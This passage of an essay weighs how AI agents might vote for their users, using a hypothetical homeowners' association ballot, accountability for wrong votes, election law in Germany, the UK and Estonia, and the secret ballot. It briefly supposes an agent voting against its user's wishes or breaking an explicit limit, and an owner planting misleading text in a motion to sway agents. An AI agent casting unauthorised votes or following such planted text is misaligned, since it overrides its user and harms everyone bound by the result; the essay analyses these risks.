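|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides and votes | The agent may steer the user's opinion |
| Vote the user must confirm | Approves or changes each ballot | Approval may become a formality, and the user may miss the discussion |
| Revocable standing mandate | Sets limits and can step in or end the mandate | The mandate may not cover the question, the user may not notice a bad vote, and the user misses the discussion |
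| Irrevocable automated vote | Nothing after setting up the agent | The same as for a standing mandate, and nobody can correct a mistake |

There is little dispute about letting agents advise their users. Lazar and Manuali want language models "kept well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes", but think they could help people find, translate and understand political information. AI Frontiers also says that, for now, it wants more civic engagement by humans. The main remaining concern is whose interests the adviser serves. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a company whose agent browses the internet for its users would control what they see and how the agent presents it, which could change their beliefs over time.

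Requiring users to confirm each vote largely answers the objection about authorisation, but it takes time. AI Frontiers describes a possible future in which ballots have hundreds of items. If Ruth spent two minutes on each of 300 items, she would need ten hours. At five seconds each, she would finish in 25 minutes but would have time to read little more than the titles. Confirmation therefore suits a few important votes better than many small ones.

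Most of the real disagreement is about standing mandates. Ending a mandate does not by itself undo a vote. Ruth could dismiss her agent after the heat-pump ballot, but its vote would stand, whereas *Habermolt* users can both dismiss their agent and undo its vote. Exxon's shareholders can override their standing instruction, but this protects them only if they act before the meeting.

The advantage of an irrevocable vote is that other people can rely on it. Suppose Ruth's agent promises to support a bicycle shed if a neighbour's agent supports payment by instalments. The neighbour has less reason to agree if Ruth can withdraw her support afterwards. Groups in collective risk games also seem to benefit from commitments that can't be withdrawn. But Ruth could get much of this benefit by confirming the deal herself and making only that vote binding.

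### Who answers for a vote the user would have rejected

Suppose the heat pump motion passes by 61 votes to 59, and Ruth later discovers that her agent voted yes when she would have voted no. If it had voted as she wanted, the vote would have been tied and the motion would have failed. The mistake affects all 120 owners, who must together pay $480,000.

Ruth's neighbours accepted the ballot in good faith, and they would have reason to object if she could change it after seeing the result. Any owner on the losing side could also falsely claim that an agent had made a mistake. The association could avoid these problems by having agents submit their ballots a few days early and notifying each owner, who could then change the vote until the deadline. Nobody would count the ballots before then. It would be fair to expect Ruth to accept a vote she had been told about and could easily have changed.

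Who should be blamed depends on what went wrong. If Ruth gave vague instructions or ignored a clear notice, much of the responsibility is hers. If the agent broke an explicit limit, or an update changed its voting without warning, the provider should be held responsible. An owner who planted misleading text in the motion to sway the agents would be responsible for doing so, and the association would share the blame if it had accepted agents' ballots without checking who had authorised them. Lazar and Manuali note that people can be held to account for their errors but language models can't, so a rule that blames "the agent" leaves nobody responsible.

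Ruth would need records to show which of these had happened. A log of the agent's actions may show that it voted yes, but she would also need the mandate, the version of the profile it used and the text it read. Without them, neither she nor the provider could prove whether her instructions or the provider's model was at fault.

### Public elections

Election law in some countries rules out voting by an AI agent. Under section 14 of Germany's Federal Elections Act, voters must exercise their right to vote personally, and nobody may vote as their representative. The United Kingdom allows proxies, but under Schedule 4 to the Representation of the People Act 2000 a proxy must be a person legally able to vote in that kind of election, which excludes software. These laws don't stop a voter or a human proxy from following an AI system's advice.

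Estonia has offered electronic voting since 2005, and 99% of its citizens have a digital identity, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). The system lets people submit a vote through software but doesn't authorise software to choose for them. An agent with access to its user's digital identity and codes might be able to submit a ballot, but that wouldn't make it lawful. Estonian voters can replace an electronic vote with a later one while voting is open, so they already have the correction period that Ruth's association would need. The rules in these three countries show that allowing electronic ballots or human proxies is not the same as allowing votes by AI agents, though exceptions may exist elsewhere.

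A country that wanted to allow such votes would also have to protect the secret ballot. Lavi accepts that digital voting puts anonymity at risk, but argues that armies and banks keep their systems secure and that people now care less about political privacy. Lavi adds that the need for secrecy might disappear if agents spread political power widely enough. But secrecy also protects people from pressure by those close to them, because a voter who can't prove how they voted is harder to bribe or threaten. An agent that keeps a full record of its actions creates such proof. Good security can keep strangers from reading the record, but it doesn't protect a user whose employer or partner demands to see it.
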